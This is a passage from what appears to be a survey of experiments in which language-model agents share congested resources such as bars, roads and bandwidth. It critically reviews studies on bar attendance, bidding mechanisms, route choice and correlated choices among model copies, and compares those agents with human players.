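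Groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce but increased it when capacity was plentiful. With 15 agents and 6 units, the overload rate was 11.9 percentage points lower at Level 5 than at Level 4, but with 10 units it was 8.9 points higher. Johnson attributes this reversal to group size. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three is too large for two units but fits within four, so the effect reverses when capacity becomes large enough for a group.

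The formula suggests an even simpler explanation. The seven dispositions start out evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so apart from the middle agent, every agent with disposition d has a counterpart with 1 − d. If the two get the same forecast, their chances of asking add up to exactly 1. The middle agent asks half the time. The three pairs and the middle agent therefore make 3.5 requests per round on average, whatever the models predict and however much capacity there is.

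Seven agents tossing fair coins would also make 3.5 requests on average. The table compares their overload rates with those of Level 1, which follow from the same binomial formula:

| Units of capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1, asking with probability C/N** | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
| **Fair coins** | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |

Fair coin tosses produce a crossover between three and four units, a capacity ratio of about 0.5. Johnson reports a rate of 91.5 percent for Level 5 with one unit, which is also close to the 94 percent in the table. A population can produce such a crossover without intelligence, learning or groups if it makes about the same number of requests at every level of capacity. These similarities do not prove that the elaborate populations behave like coin tosses, because their dispositions adapt and their choices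 can be correlated.

The good results at high capacity also come partly from agents leaving units unused. Johnson notes that demand at Level 5 stayed at three or four requests even when there was room for more. With six units, at least two typically went unused. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and five charging stations to invest in diverse models and reinforcement learning, but such a system might avoid queues mainly by keeping cars away from free chargers.

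The term "winning" can also be misleading, because only agents that wait can win when the resource is overloaded. With one unit, agents at Level 5 that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2 percent of rounds, which Johnson describes as individuals profiting while the system fails. Since the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, these agents must have earned at least nine-tenths of their wins by waiting.

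There are further reasons to doubt that the experiment shows what its title claims, that more intelligence makes things worse:

- **The simplest agents get the answer in advance.** Johnson's scenario is one in which agents know neither C nor N. But someone has to know both to give the Level 1 agents their probability of C/N, and that knowledge may account for much of their success at low capacity.
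- **Learning changes one number.** At Level 4, an agent adapts only by making small random changes to its disposition, so its model never gets better at forecasting.
- **The groups come from added software.** A separate program assigns agents to groups according to their dispositions and how well the groups do. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.
- **The models are small and old.** GPT-2 came out in 2019. Johnson argues that phones and cars without a reliable connection would run models of about this size, and cites the results of Mori and Johnson as evidence that larger models do no better. That comparison has the problems already described.

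Higher levels also don't use more capable models. They add diversity, adaptation and groups, so the experiment tests those additions and not intelligence.

### Agents that can talk

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle. In each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square and send a message to others within a distance of 5. The bar counted as crowded when 12 or more agents were inside. The prompt set no goal and did not mention the threshold, and only agents inside the bar learned whether it was crowded.

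Most agents headed for the bar anyway, often after gathering outside. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the threshold. The bar was therefore uncomfortable for much of the time, so the agents coordinated less well than an average so close to 12 may suggest. If attendance had settled at 11, almost as many agents would have been inside and all of them would have been comfortable.

Agents inside the bar responded to crowding. They stayed where they were in 76.5 percent of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4 percent when it was crowded. Agents that had been in the bar longer before it filled up were less likely to leave. In one run, an agent repeatedly went outside to make room for others.

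Agents outside the bar stayed put in 39.0 percent of steps when it was comfortable and in 81.2 percent when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for a better moment. But agents outside could learn about the crowd only through messages, and agents inside could not message them directly. Crowding also came later in the runs, when some agents had already settled into groups outside, so timing may explain part of the difference.

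When Takata and colleagues replaced the word "bar" with "library", agents went in individually without gathering first. Their behaviour therefore depended partly on what the model had learned about bars. Similarly, the housemates in the GovSim trash story behaved differently from the fishers. A designer who tests agents in one story cannot assume they will handle the same capacity limit the same way in another.

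The experiment cannot show whether talking reduced crowding, because it had no comparison group of silent agents. It also had no payoffs, so there is no equilibrium to compare the result with.

### Agents that can watch one another

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varies how many other agents each agent can observe, instead of varying messages. Ten agents using the small model Qwen2.5-7B play 20 rounds of the bar game. An agent that goes to the bar scores 10 if at most six agents go and −2 if seven or more do, while an agent that stays home scores 1. Every agent knows its own history and the previous round's attendance. Each added link also shows one agent the past choices of another, so with 90 links every agent sees the choices of all the others.

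They measure welfare as the group's total payoff, with later rounds discounted by 5 percent per round:

| Links | 0 | 25 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Welfare** | 192 | 196 | 154 | 125 |

A few links made little difference, but full visibility lowered welfare by about a third. At the optimum, six agents would go to the bar every round and four would stay at home, giving a welfare of 821. Welfare would be 128 if everybody always stayed at home. It is also 128 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, because there, as in Arthur's original problem, nobody is better off for having the bar. Agents with few or no links did better than this equilibrium but remained far from the optimum, and those with full visibility gained almost nothing from having a bar.

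Ilami and Heydari also found that agents in the bar game tended to avoid the choice that the agents they observed had just made. This is sensible for one agent, but when many agents do it at once, too many switch, like the three agents that kept switching servers in the congestion-game example.

Who observed whom also mattered. Among networks with 40 links, welfare was highest (163) when a few well-connected agents formed a hub, and lowest (110) in a "barbell" network, where two tight clusters had hardly any links between them. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into its own bad pattern. The networks differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference.

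In their other games, more links helped or made no difference when agents benefited from doing the same thing, and did harm when agents could benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves. The researchers tested one model, with one crowding game and 12 runs per setting, and don't claim that this pattern holds for every model. They chose the payoffs and wording after pilot runs, partly to keep the agents from herding at home. The results show that visibility can do harm, but the size of the loss may be specific to this setup.

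### Bidding for a share

In all these games, an agent gets either a whole unit or nothing. An operator can divide some capacity, such as bandwidth, into shares of any size and let agents bid for them. In the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, agent i pays its bid xᵢ and receives the share

xᵢ/X

of the capacity, where X is the sum of all bids. If the total capacity counts as 1, the price per unit is X.

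If agents ignored their effect on the price, each would raise its bid until another unit of capacity was worth exactly what it cost. Capacity would then go to those who valued it most. But an agent with a large share notices that bidding more drives up the price of everything it buys. It stops when

(value of another unit) · (1 − its share) = price.

Suppose one agent values capacity at 1 per unit and a crowd of very small agents values it at 1/2. The small agents bid the price up to 1/2. The large agent then stops at half the capacity, because 1 · (1 − 1/2) = 1/2. The total value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, compared with 1 if the large agent had received everything.

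This example is the worst case. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* that users who anticipate their effect on the price still obtain at least 3/4 of the maximum total value. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4/3, the same bound as for large numbers of drivers on roads with linear costs. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) explains that the bound requires concave valuations, meaning that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. If agents know only the probabilities of one another's valuations, the guarantee drops to half the maximum. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) notes that, in return for this loss, operators need only a single number from each agent, whereas the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an established alternative,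 requires far more information.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents play the bidding game. In their two-agent example, capacity is worth 2 per unit to each agent. At equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5, receives half the capacity and is left with 0.5 after paying.

The prompt largely determined what the agents did. Agents prompted to maximize their payoff in the current round only converged to the equilibrium. Agents prompted to maximize their total payoff over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first bids. Agents given no information about the number of rounds alternated unpredictably between short-term and long-term play.

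In another version, the prompt explained that if all agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay less. It told them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. In one run, an agent cut its bid to 0.1 and kept it there when the other bid 0.2, expecting the other to follow. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9 per round. If one then raised its bid to 0.35, it would earn about 1.2 in that round, but the agents still approached the lowest bids.

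The prompt had supplied the cooperative strategy, so the experiment is better evidence that the agents could carry out such a plan than that they would come up with one. Yao and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a tendency to cooperate.

Lower bids also didn't improve the use of the capacity. When both agents value it equally, every way of dividing it has the same total value, so the equilibrium wastes nothing. If both bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the agents keep their shares and the operator's income drops from 1 to 0.2, so an operator would probably call the low bids collusion. Yao and colleagues connect the agents' low payoffs at equilibrium with the 3/4 bound, but that bound covers only the capacity's value to its users, not what they pay.

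The second game has the same payoffs as the overuse game, with A = 15 and b = 1, so cooperation reduces overuse as well as saving money. Two agents started at the equilibrium of 5 units each and reached the optimum of 3.75 each by the fifth round. Near the end of a ten-round game, one agent raised its use to 4.5 and then to 5.25, as a selfish player would when few or no future rounds remain.

In games with more than two agents, the agents cooperated only if they could see what each of the others did. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though they needed only the total to calculate their payoffs. Seeing individual actions helped these agents but harmed those in the bar game of Ilami and Heydari. A likely reason is that bidders save money by copying one another's low bids, whereas at the bar some agents have to do the opposite of the others.

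## Experiments: language-model agents and people choosing between congested roads

Agents in the bar problem can stay home if they expect the bar to be full, but commuters in a road-choice game have to take some road. Theory predicts an equilibrium in which no commuter could arrive sooner by being the only one to switch roads. Some groups of language-model agents have reached this equilibrium.

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, simulated 40 commuters who chose between two routes every day for 20 days. With f₁ commuters on the first route and f₂ on the second, the travel times in minutes were

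20 + 3f₁ and 40 + f₂.

On the first day, all 40 agents took the first route, which is faster when empty, and each needed 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 used the first route and 25 the second, and every trip took 65 minutes. An agent that moved from the first route to the second would then have needed 66 minutes, and one that moved the other way would have needed 68, so the agents stayed where they were. This equilibrium is close to optimal, since the best possible split averages 64.4 minutes.

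The prompts helped the agents by reminding them that other commuters were adjusting too and by describing a reluctance to change habits, which Liu and colleagues call behavioural inertia. Inertia helped agents with identical settings make different choices in the same situation. It probably works like a low learning rate in the two-server game, where users who react too strongly all overshoot together.

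In a second simulation, 40 agents chose when to leave home for work, which started at 9:00. They shared one road with a bottleneck that let through one car a minute. A minute of travel was as bad as arriving three minutes early, and a minute of lateness was as bad as arriving ten minutes early. At equilibrium, the first and last agents to arrive meet no queue, so the first agent's earliness must be as bad as the last agent's lateness. Forty arrivals take 40 minutes, so they run from about 8:24 to 9:04. The simulated agents arrived between 8:30 and 9:07, which Liu and colleagues consider very close to the equilibrium.

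This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bottleneck that releases one car a minute will spread 40 arrivals over about 40 minutes whenever the cars reach it close together. Departure times are a better test, and they didn't match the theory. In the last ten days, 97 percent of the agents left between 8:00 and 8:15, compared with about 56 percent at equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt. Without the reminder about other commuters, agents left earlier and earlier to escape the congestion that their own early departures had caused. Without inertia, they made large adjustments after every delay and settled slowly or not at all. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons.

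### Braess's network and the form of the history

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari placed 18 GPT-4o agents on a Braess network, where an extra link can make everyone's trip slower. They copied a laboratory experiment with 18 people that Rapoport and colleagues published in 2009. Each agent on a narrow link loses 10 points for every agent using it, while each agent on a wide link always loses 210. Without the extra link, each of the two routes has one narrow and one wide link. In equilibrium, the agents split evenly between the routes, and each loses 90 + 210 = 300 points. The extra link lets agents use both narrow links. If all 18 do so, each loses 180 + 180 = 360 points.

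A narrow link never costs more than 180, so the bridge route is cheaper for each agent whatever the others do. An agent that worked this out would take the bridge route in every round.

Whether the agents did so depended on how the researchers presented the history of the game. An agent saw either the whole chat, including its own earlier reasoning, or a summary of past rounds. The history covered either everyone's routes or only the agent's own. It reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route that round. Over 40 rounds, these were the average numbers of agents on the bridge:

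| History contains | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs, everyone's routes** | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| **Payoffs, own route only** | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| **Regret, everyone's routes** | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| **Regret, own route only** | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The people in the original experiment averaged 14.8, and the equilibrium is 18. Regret probably helped because it nearly reveals which route to choose. An agent on the bridge always has a regret of zero, while one on either of the other routes always has at least 30.

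Seeing everyone's routes moved the agents away from equilibrium. The researchers found that the agents tried, in their written reasoning, to predict what others would do next, and often then made a mistaken choice. One agent, for example, expected many drivers to switch to a route and then switched to it as well. The researchers adapted the agents' instructions from those for the human subjects. The adapted instructions said that each player would see its payoff and the number of drivers on every route, so people apparently approached equilibrium with the kind of information that left GPT-4o agents furthest from it.

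The study treats closeness to equilibrium as success, but the equilibrium on this network is bad for the agents. Their total cost is lowest, at an average of about 298 points each, when two to four of them use the bridge and the rest split as evenly as possible. The forms of history that brought agents closer to equilibrium generally lowered their payoffs.

On the network without the bridge, where the equilibrium is optimal, summaries clearly helped the agents. With a full chat, each route had about nine agents on average, but in a typical round the less crowded route had only around 15 percent of the agents. With splits that uneven, the average cost per agent is at least 344 points. With summaries, the less crowded route typically had around 40 percent of the agents, and the average cost can be as low as 304. As in the two-server game, the averages for each route looked balanced even when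 the group was wasting a lot of time.

### Four messages about two identical roads

Ezaki and colleagues kept the form of the history constant and changed the public message that all agents received. In their game of two identical roads, a trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes on a road that n of the N commuters use. If a share p of the commuters takes road A, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

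Small imbalances therefore add little to the average travel time. A 60:40 split adds 1.6 minutes, and having everyone on one road adds 40. If 50 commuters each tossed a coin to choose a road, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

The main experiment used 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning. They played 60 rounds, and Ezaki and colleagues ran the game ten times with each of four messages:

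- **No report.** Agents knew only their own recent trips.
- **Numbers.** The message gave yesterday's travel time on both roads.
- **Tip.** The message named the road that had been less crowded, in the form "Route B is currently less crowded."
- **Tip and warning.** The message added that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so that road might become congested.

The results below leave out the first five rounds:

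| Message | Agents taking yesterday's emptier road | Agents changing roads each day | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No report** | 96% | 99% | 96 |
| **Numbers** | 69% | 66% | 71 |
| **Tip** | 54% | 71% | 64 |
| **Tip and warning** | 4% | 7% | 95 |

Without a report, the agents behaved like the three agents that keep switching servers together. In one run, they reached a 29:21 split on the second day. The next day, everyone on the slower road moved to the faster one and only two agents went the other way, making the split 2:48. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every day.

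When agents received both the tip and the warning, about 96 percent of them used the same road day after day. They avoided the emptier road because the warning said drivers would rush to it. It was still the emptier road the next day, so the message recommended it again with the same warning.

These two failures look like opposites, yet they cost almost the same. The roads are identical, so what matters is how far the share of agents on yesterday's emptier road is from one half. Shares of 96 and 4 percent are equally far from it. If that share has an average of f, the cost formula becomes

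average trip = 60 + 160[(f − ½)² + variance of the share].

With the tip alone, the average response f was close to one half and added only 0.4 minutes, while variation between days added another 4 minutes. With numbers, the average response added about 6 minutes and the variation about 5.

Numeric reports had the opposite effect on the simulated drivers in the same study, increasing their average trip from 61 minutes without a report to 91 minutes. A likely reason is that the reports gave drivers with different experiences the same estimates, so they began to switch roads at the same time. The GPT agents were already doing this, and numeric reports reduced how many switched at once.

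### A jam that any agent could leave

The crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium, since at a 47:3 split any agent on the crowded road could cut its trip from 95.2 to 26.4 minutes if it alone switched roads. The agents had enough information to notice this. They could read in their prompt that a road takes about 100 minutes when almost everyone uses it and about 20 when it is nearly empty, and they could see their repeated slow trips in their own history.

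The agents did not correct the mistake in any of the ten runs, even when Ezaki and colleagues extended them to 100 rounds. In smaller groups of 20, the few agents that took the emptier road had a fast trip but nearly always went back to the crowded road the next day. In one of the main runs, 89 percent of the reasons agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though these reasons may not be what caused the choices.

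The agents did respond immediately to a new message. In five further runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with numbers on day 31. At least 96 percent of agents then took the road that had been nearly empty, so the jam moved there, and trips that day still took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes between days 36 and 50. When the researchers instead replaced the numbers with the tip and warning, no agent in any of five runs took the recommended road on the first day.

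Adding numbers to the tip made it more persuasive, so more agents followed it at the same time and the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes. Adding numbers to the combined tip and warning reduced the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes. The wording also mattered. A stronger warning produced trips of almost 100 minutes, one paraphrase changed nothing, and another reduced the average to 83.

### Warning only some of the agents

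Average trips were shorter when a minority of agents was warned than when all or none were. The average was about 64 minutes when 12 of the 50 agents received the tip and warning and the other 38 received numbers, 71 minutes when all received numbers, and 95 minutes when all received the warning.

The two messages push agents in opposite directions. Numbers send about 70 percent of agents to yesterday's emptier road, which is somewhat too many, while the warning sends only 4 percent there. If a share x of agents receives the warning and each group keeps its usual response, the roads balance on average when

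0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 0.5,

or x = 0.30. The warning is so strong that a few agents who receive it can offset the moderate overreaction of the rest.

This calculation predicts the best share fairly well but underestimates the average travel time. With 12 agents warned, it gives 60.2 minutes, more than 3 minutes below the observed average, partly because it ignores variation between days. To use it, an operator would also have to know how each group responds, and those responses changed with the model and its settings.

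### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues call a run "frozen" if three conditions hold: the busier road carries at least 75 percent of agents on average, at most 20 percent of agents switch per day, and the same road has the majority for at least ten days in a row. They tested other models and settings in groups of 50, with five runs per message:

| Model | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) | Frozen runs, tip | Frozen runs, tip and warning |
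|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning** | 65.2 | 94.0 | 0 | 5 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning** | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning** | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning** | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning** | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 | 5 |

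The warning made Claude and Gemini agents avoid the recommended road more, as it did with GPT-5.4-mini, but it added only about 3 minutes to the Claude agents' trips and 5 minutes to the Gemini agents' trips. One reason is that most of them already avoided that road when they got only the tip, which 26 percent of Claude agents and 24 percent of Gemini agents followed, so the warning could do less harm.

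These models may therefore have used the roads badly even though none of their runs counted as frozen. Three of Claude's five runs with the warning fell outside that definition only because slightly more than 20 percent of agents switched per day, and the average trip in those three runs took about 90 minutes.

Reasoning had no consistent effect either. It prevented GPT-5.4-mini from freezing, although the warning still made its trips longer in every pair of runs. In GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, default reasoning produced the jam even without the warning, probably because Luna's agents came up with the warning themselves. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues examined, Luna agents that saw only the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 88 percent of their reasons, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning.

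An agent that thinks one step ahead expects the others to take the recommended road, so it avoids that road. This works if the others haven't thought that far. If they are copies of the same model, they have probably also decided to avoid the recommended road, which would make it the best choice.

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, reminding agents about other commuters seems to have had the opposite effect, since agents settled with the reminder and got stuck in a cycle without it. That simulation differed in several ways, including that it told agents to be reluctant to change. Telling agents to anticipate one another can evidently help or harm, depending on what else the prompt contains and what the agents would have done otherwise.

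### Rooms of people

In September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people play the game online, in 12 rooms of 20, for 40 rounds. Participants in six rooms received numbers, and those in the other six received the tip and warning. Participants earned a fixed payment and a bonus of up to £2 that rose as their own average travel time fell.

The human groups' trips averaged 62.0 minutes with numbers and 61.8 with the warning. Groups of the same size made up of GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions. Twenty people choosing roads by coin toss would also average 62.0 minutes, so the human groups did no better than chance, but they avoided the large imbalances that the agents created.

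The groups stayed balanced even though many people had a strong habit of either following the tip or avoiding it, and these habits persisted from the first half of the session to the second. With the warning, people followed the tip 51 percent of the time on average. Of 100 GPT agents given the same message, 98 followed the tip less than 10 percent of the time, compared with only 11 of 120 people. When asked how they usually responded to the warning, 38 people said they took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they took the other road because they expected others to switch.

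*Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) describes similar variety in an earlier experiment. Fifteen people chose 160 times between an expressway, which was quick but easily congested, and a slower road with more capacity. Some strongly preferred one road throughout, while others changed their pattern over time. Such variety could keep roads balanced, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether it caused the balance in their rooms.

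However, Mori and Johnson cite experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which human players oscillated, often reached extremes and rarely converged to a Nash equilibrium.

The comparison between people and agents is also imperfect. Ezaki and colleagues ran the two studies at different times and gave people a financial incentive. They asked every agent in its prompt to consider how other drivers might react to the same information, but did not ask people to do so. This request may have encouraged avoidance in all conditions, so it could explain part of the difference between agents and people.

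### People and agents on the same roads

Another 240 people then shared rooms with GPT-5.4-mini agents. Each of the 24 rooms had 20 seats, and agents filled 5, 10 or 15 of them. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones. The agents were not told that people were taking part.

The table includes the earlier groups without agents or without people for comparison:

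| Agents in 20 seats | People following the tip | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents almost never followed the tip, and people increasingly took the road the agents left free. In rooms with 15 agents, 62 percent of people followed the tip at the start and 95 percent did so in the last ten rounds.

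If all 15 agents stay on one road, the five people cannot balance the traffic, even if they all take the other road. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, for an average of 70 across all 20 travelers. This is the lowest average possible while the agents stay together, and the people's choices brought the actual average within about a minute of it.

People who moved to the emptier road shortened their own trips and also the agents', because they left a little more room on the crowded road. If people had kept following the tip half the time, as in the all-human rooms, the travel-time formula implies that trips would have taken about 59 minutes for people and 86 for agents.

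People did this without accurately knowing what share of the players were AI. After the game, they estimated 63, 67 and 69 percent, when the true figures were 25, 50 and 75 percent. They may have learned just from their own fast and slow trips that one road was reliably better. They changed roads after 73 percent of slow days but only 22 percent of fast days.

The way Ezaki and colleagues recruited participants limits what they can conclude about the effect of adding agents. They filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so a room's mix of people and agents could depend on when participants arrived. They also completed six of the 24 rooms after seeing earlier results, because of a server fault and a shortage of participants. Imbalance was higher with 15 agents than with 5 in all eight sets of rooms, which gives a p-value of 0.004 if the sets are independent. But some sets shared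 recruitment periods. If each pair that the researchers planned to recruit together counts as one set, the p-value is 0.0625, the lowest possible with four pairs.

The room average does not show how unequal the outcome was between people and agents. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per trip, but none of the 240 agents did. In rooms with 15 agents, someone who had sent an agent would have spent about 37 minutes longer on the road than someone who had chosen for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues caution that their game only assigned travel times to seats, and that nobody had delegated a real trip to an agent.

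## Which assumptions of the models language-model agents break

A model of a shared resource has two parts. One part describes the resource, such as how travel time rises with traffic or how fast fish stocks regrow, and it holds for any kind of user. For example, a road that carries 47 of 50 drivers is slow whether the drivers are people or AI agents. The other part describes how users choose, and language-model agents can break its assumptions.

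### Independent choices

When theorists calculate how often agents that randomize will overload a resource, they assume that the agents choose independently. Suppose N agents each ask for the resource with probability p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i asks and 0 if it doesn't, so that total demand A is the sum of all the Xᵢ. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If r is the correlation between any two agents, each pair adds r · p(1 − p), so

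Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With 50 agents and p = ½, average demand is 25. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is √12.5, or about 3.5. If r is 0.3, the square bracket equals 15.7 and the standard deviation rises to 14. On the two identical roads of Ezaki and colleagues, where an even split takes 60 minutes, a standard deviation of 3.5 adds 0.8 minutes to the average trip, and a standard deviation of 14 adds 12.6 minutes.

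Even a weak correlation matters in a large group, because the formula multiplies it by N − 1. With 50 agents, an r of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance. When users act independently, the share of them that asks for the resource becomes steadier as their number grows, which makes the resource easier to manage. When their requests are correlated, that share keeps varying however many users there are. At p = ½ and r = 0.3, its standard deviation stays above 27 percentage points.

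Agents' choices can be correlated even if the agents don't communicate. Copies of one model that read the same prompt draw their answers separately, so their choices within a round are independent. Their choices become correlated across rounds if something they all read, such as a public message, shifts all their probabilities together. For example, if every agent asks with probability 23 percent in half the rounds and 77 percent in the other half, the correlation r is about 0.3.

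Besides correlation, overload can result from agents asking too often, as Mori and Johnson's optimists did. Giving such agents different messages would help only if it also lowered p.

The correlation can also be slightly negative. If exactly 25 of the 50 agents ask in every round and they take turns, demand doesn't vary and the average correlation between two agents is −1/49. Agents that randomize independently can't keep demand constant in this way.

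### Copies that try to differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well agents can avoid making the same choice. They put 12 open questions, such as "name a city", to 16 language models and 301 people. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were to match another subject's answer, and a third group was to give a different one. The agreement rate is the chance that two subjects name the same thing:

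| | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Although the models responded to the incentive, copies trying to give different answers agreed almost as often as people trying to give the same one. The copies' written reasoning shows that they generally understood the task and looked for an obscure answer, but copies that search in the same way often find the same one.

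The models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Copies then agreed only 12 percent of the time. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to its maximum had no statistically significant effect. Models given the personal details of 50 of the human participants were still much worse than people at giving different answers.

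The models also varied widely. When trying to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B agreed 11 or 12 percent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time. Models that reason before answering did better on average. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

These rates don't translate directly into a value of r for a road or server. There are thousands of cities to name but often only two roads, and two people who toss coins to choose a road agree half the time. The subjects also answered each question only once, so they couldn't learn from a collision.

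### The symmetry trap

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied agents that get more than one attempt. They describe a "symmetry trap" in which agents that reason alike collide when they should split up. Randomness would separate them, but it would also do so when they should act together.

Suppose N agents each pick one of K targets, and all draw from the same probability distribution. Their chance of picking N different targets is highest if every target is equally likely, and it then equals

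(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For four agents and four targets, the bound is ¾ · ½ · ¼, or 9.4 percent. For ten of each, it is 0.04 percent. Agents that share one distribution cannot exceed the bound, even with a better model or a different temperature, so to do better they need something that distinguishes them.

In the main experiment, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to clear eight targets without communicating. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and in another, only if both did. A third version mixed the two kinds of target. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" was not enough to make them pick different targets. At temperature zero, pairs with these labels never finished the first version in a test with one type of target.

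Yuan and colleagues then compared ways of instructing the agents. One was to predict the other agent's next move and respond to it. Their own prompt, Theory of Scene, tells each agent to work out from what both can see whether a target needs one agent or both. The agent then puts the targets in an order that the other could also derive, and takes the share that goes with its role. These are the percentages of episodes in which the pair finished in time:

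| Instruction | Must split up | Must act together | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the most useful action** | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| **Predict the other agent** | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| **Theory of Scene** | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Predicting each other's choices helped agents split up but made them worse at acting together. When they had to split up, their predictions were correct only about 30 percent of the time. An agent that simulates a copy of itself mostly reproduces its own reasoning.

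The Theory of Scene prompt also depends on giving the agents different roles. At a temperature of zero, two agents with identical descriptions finished the splitting task in 0.7 percent of episodes with this prompt. Labelling them "A0" and "A1" raised the rate to 93 percent, and labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100 percent.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the GovSim scenarios without conversation. With Theory of Scene, the resource lasted for an average of 85 percent of the twelve rounds, compared with 32 percent when agents predicted one another. The harvest was 400 units instead of 207. Harvesting at the sustainable rate throughout would have yielded 600.

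In longer games, however, half the groups using Theory of Scene had ruined the pasture by round 12 and the river by round 28. They usually harvested almost exactly the safe amount, then in one round divided the whole stock instead of the sustainable half. If only one of the five agents made this mistake with a full stock, 40 units would remain and grow back to 80, and the stock runs out only if all five make it in the same round.

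If half the groups fail by round 28, the chance of failure is about 2.4 percent per round. Five agents that erred independently would each have to make the mistake in nearly half of all rounds to produce that rate. These agents clearly did not, so their mistakes must have been strongly correlated. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

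Roles work well when someone can assign them. Yuan and colleagues' agents had assigned roles and a prompt that explained how to divide each kind of target. In the target game, they also shared a goal and knew how many agents there were. A company that runs all its own agents could set them up this way. The assistants of unrelated users don't know how many others there are, and nobody assigns them roles.

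### Wording and labels

In the road experiment, adding a warning to the tip made trips much longer. This conflicts with theorists' usual assumption that agents in a congestion game respond only to delays, so that renaming the roads or rewording a notice should change nothing. The wording changed the load, though travel times still depended only on that load, as the theory requires.

People also use labels to coordinate. Ballestero and colleagues recall Schelling's game in which two players win if they name the same side of a coin, and most people say heads. In a population of copies, a label can affect choices much more uniformly. Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of agents told only to take the most useful action. Reversing the list of targets for one agent raised the pairs' success on the splitting task from 41 to 95 percent of episodes, but lowered it from 97 percent to zero when they had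 to act together.

An operator can therefore still use the theory to calculate how much congestion any division of traffic would cause. But to predict which division will occur, the operator has to test the language model with the exact message it will receive, and repeat the test if the message changes.

### Moving towards better payoffs

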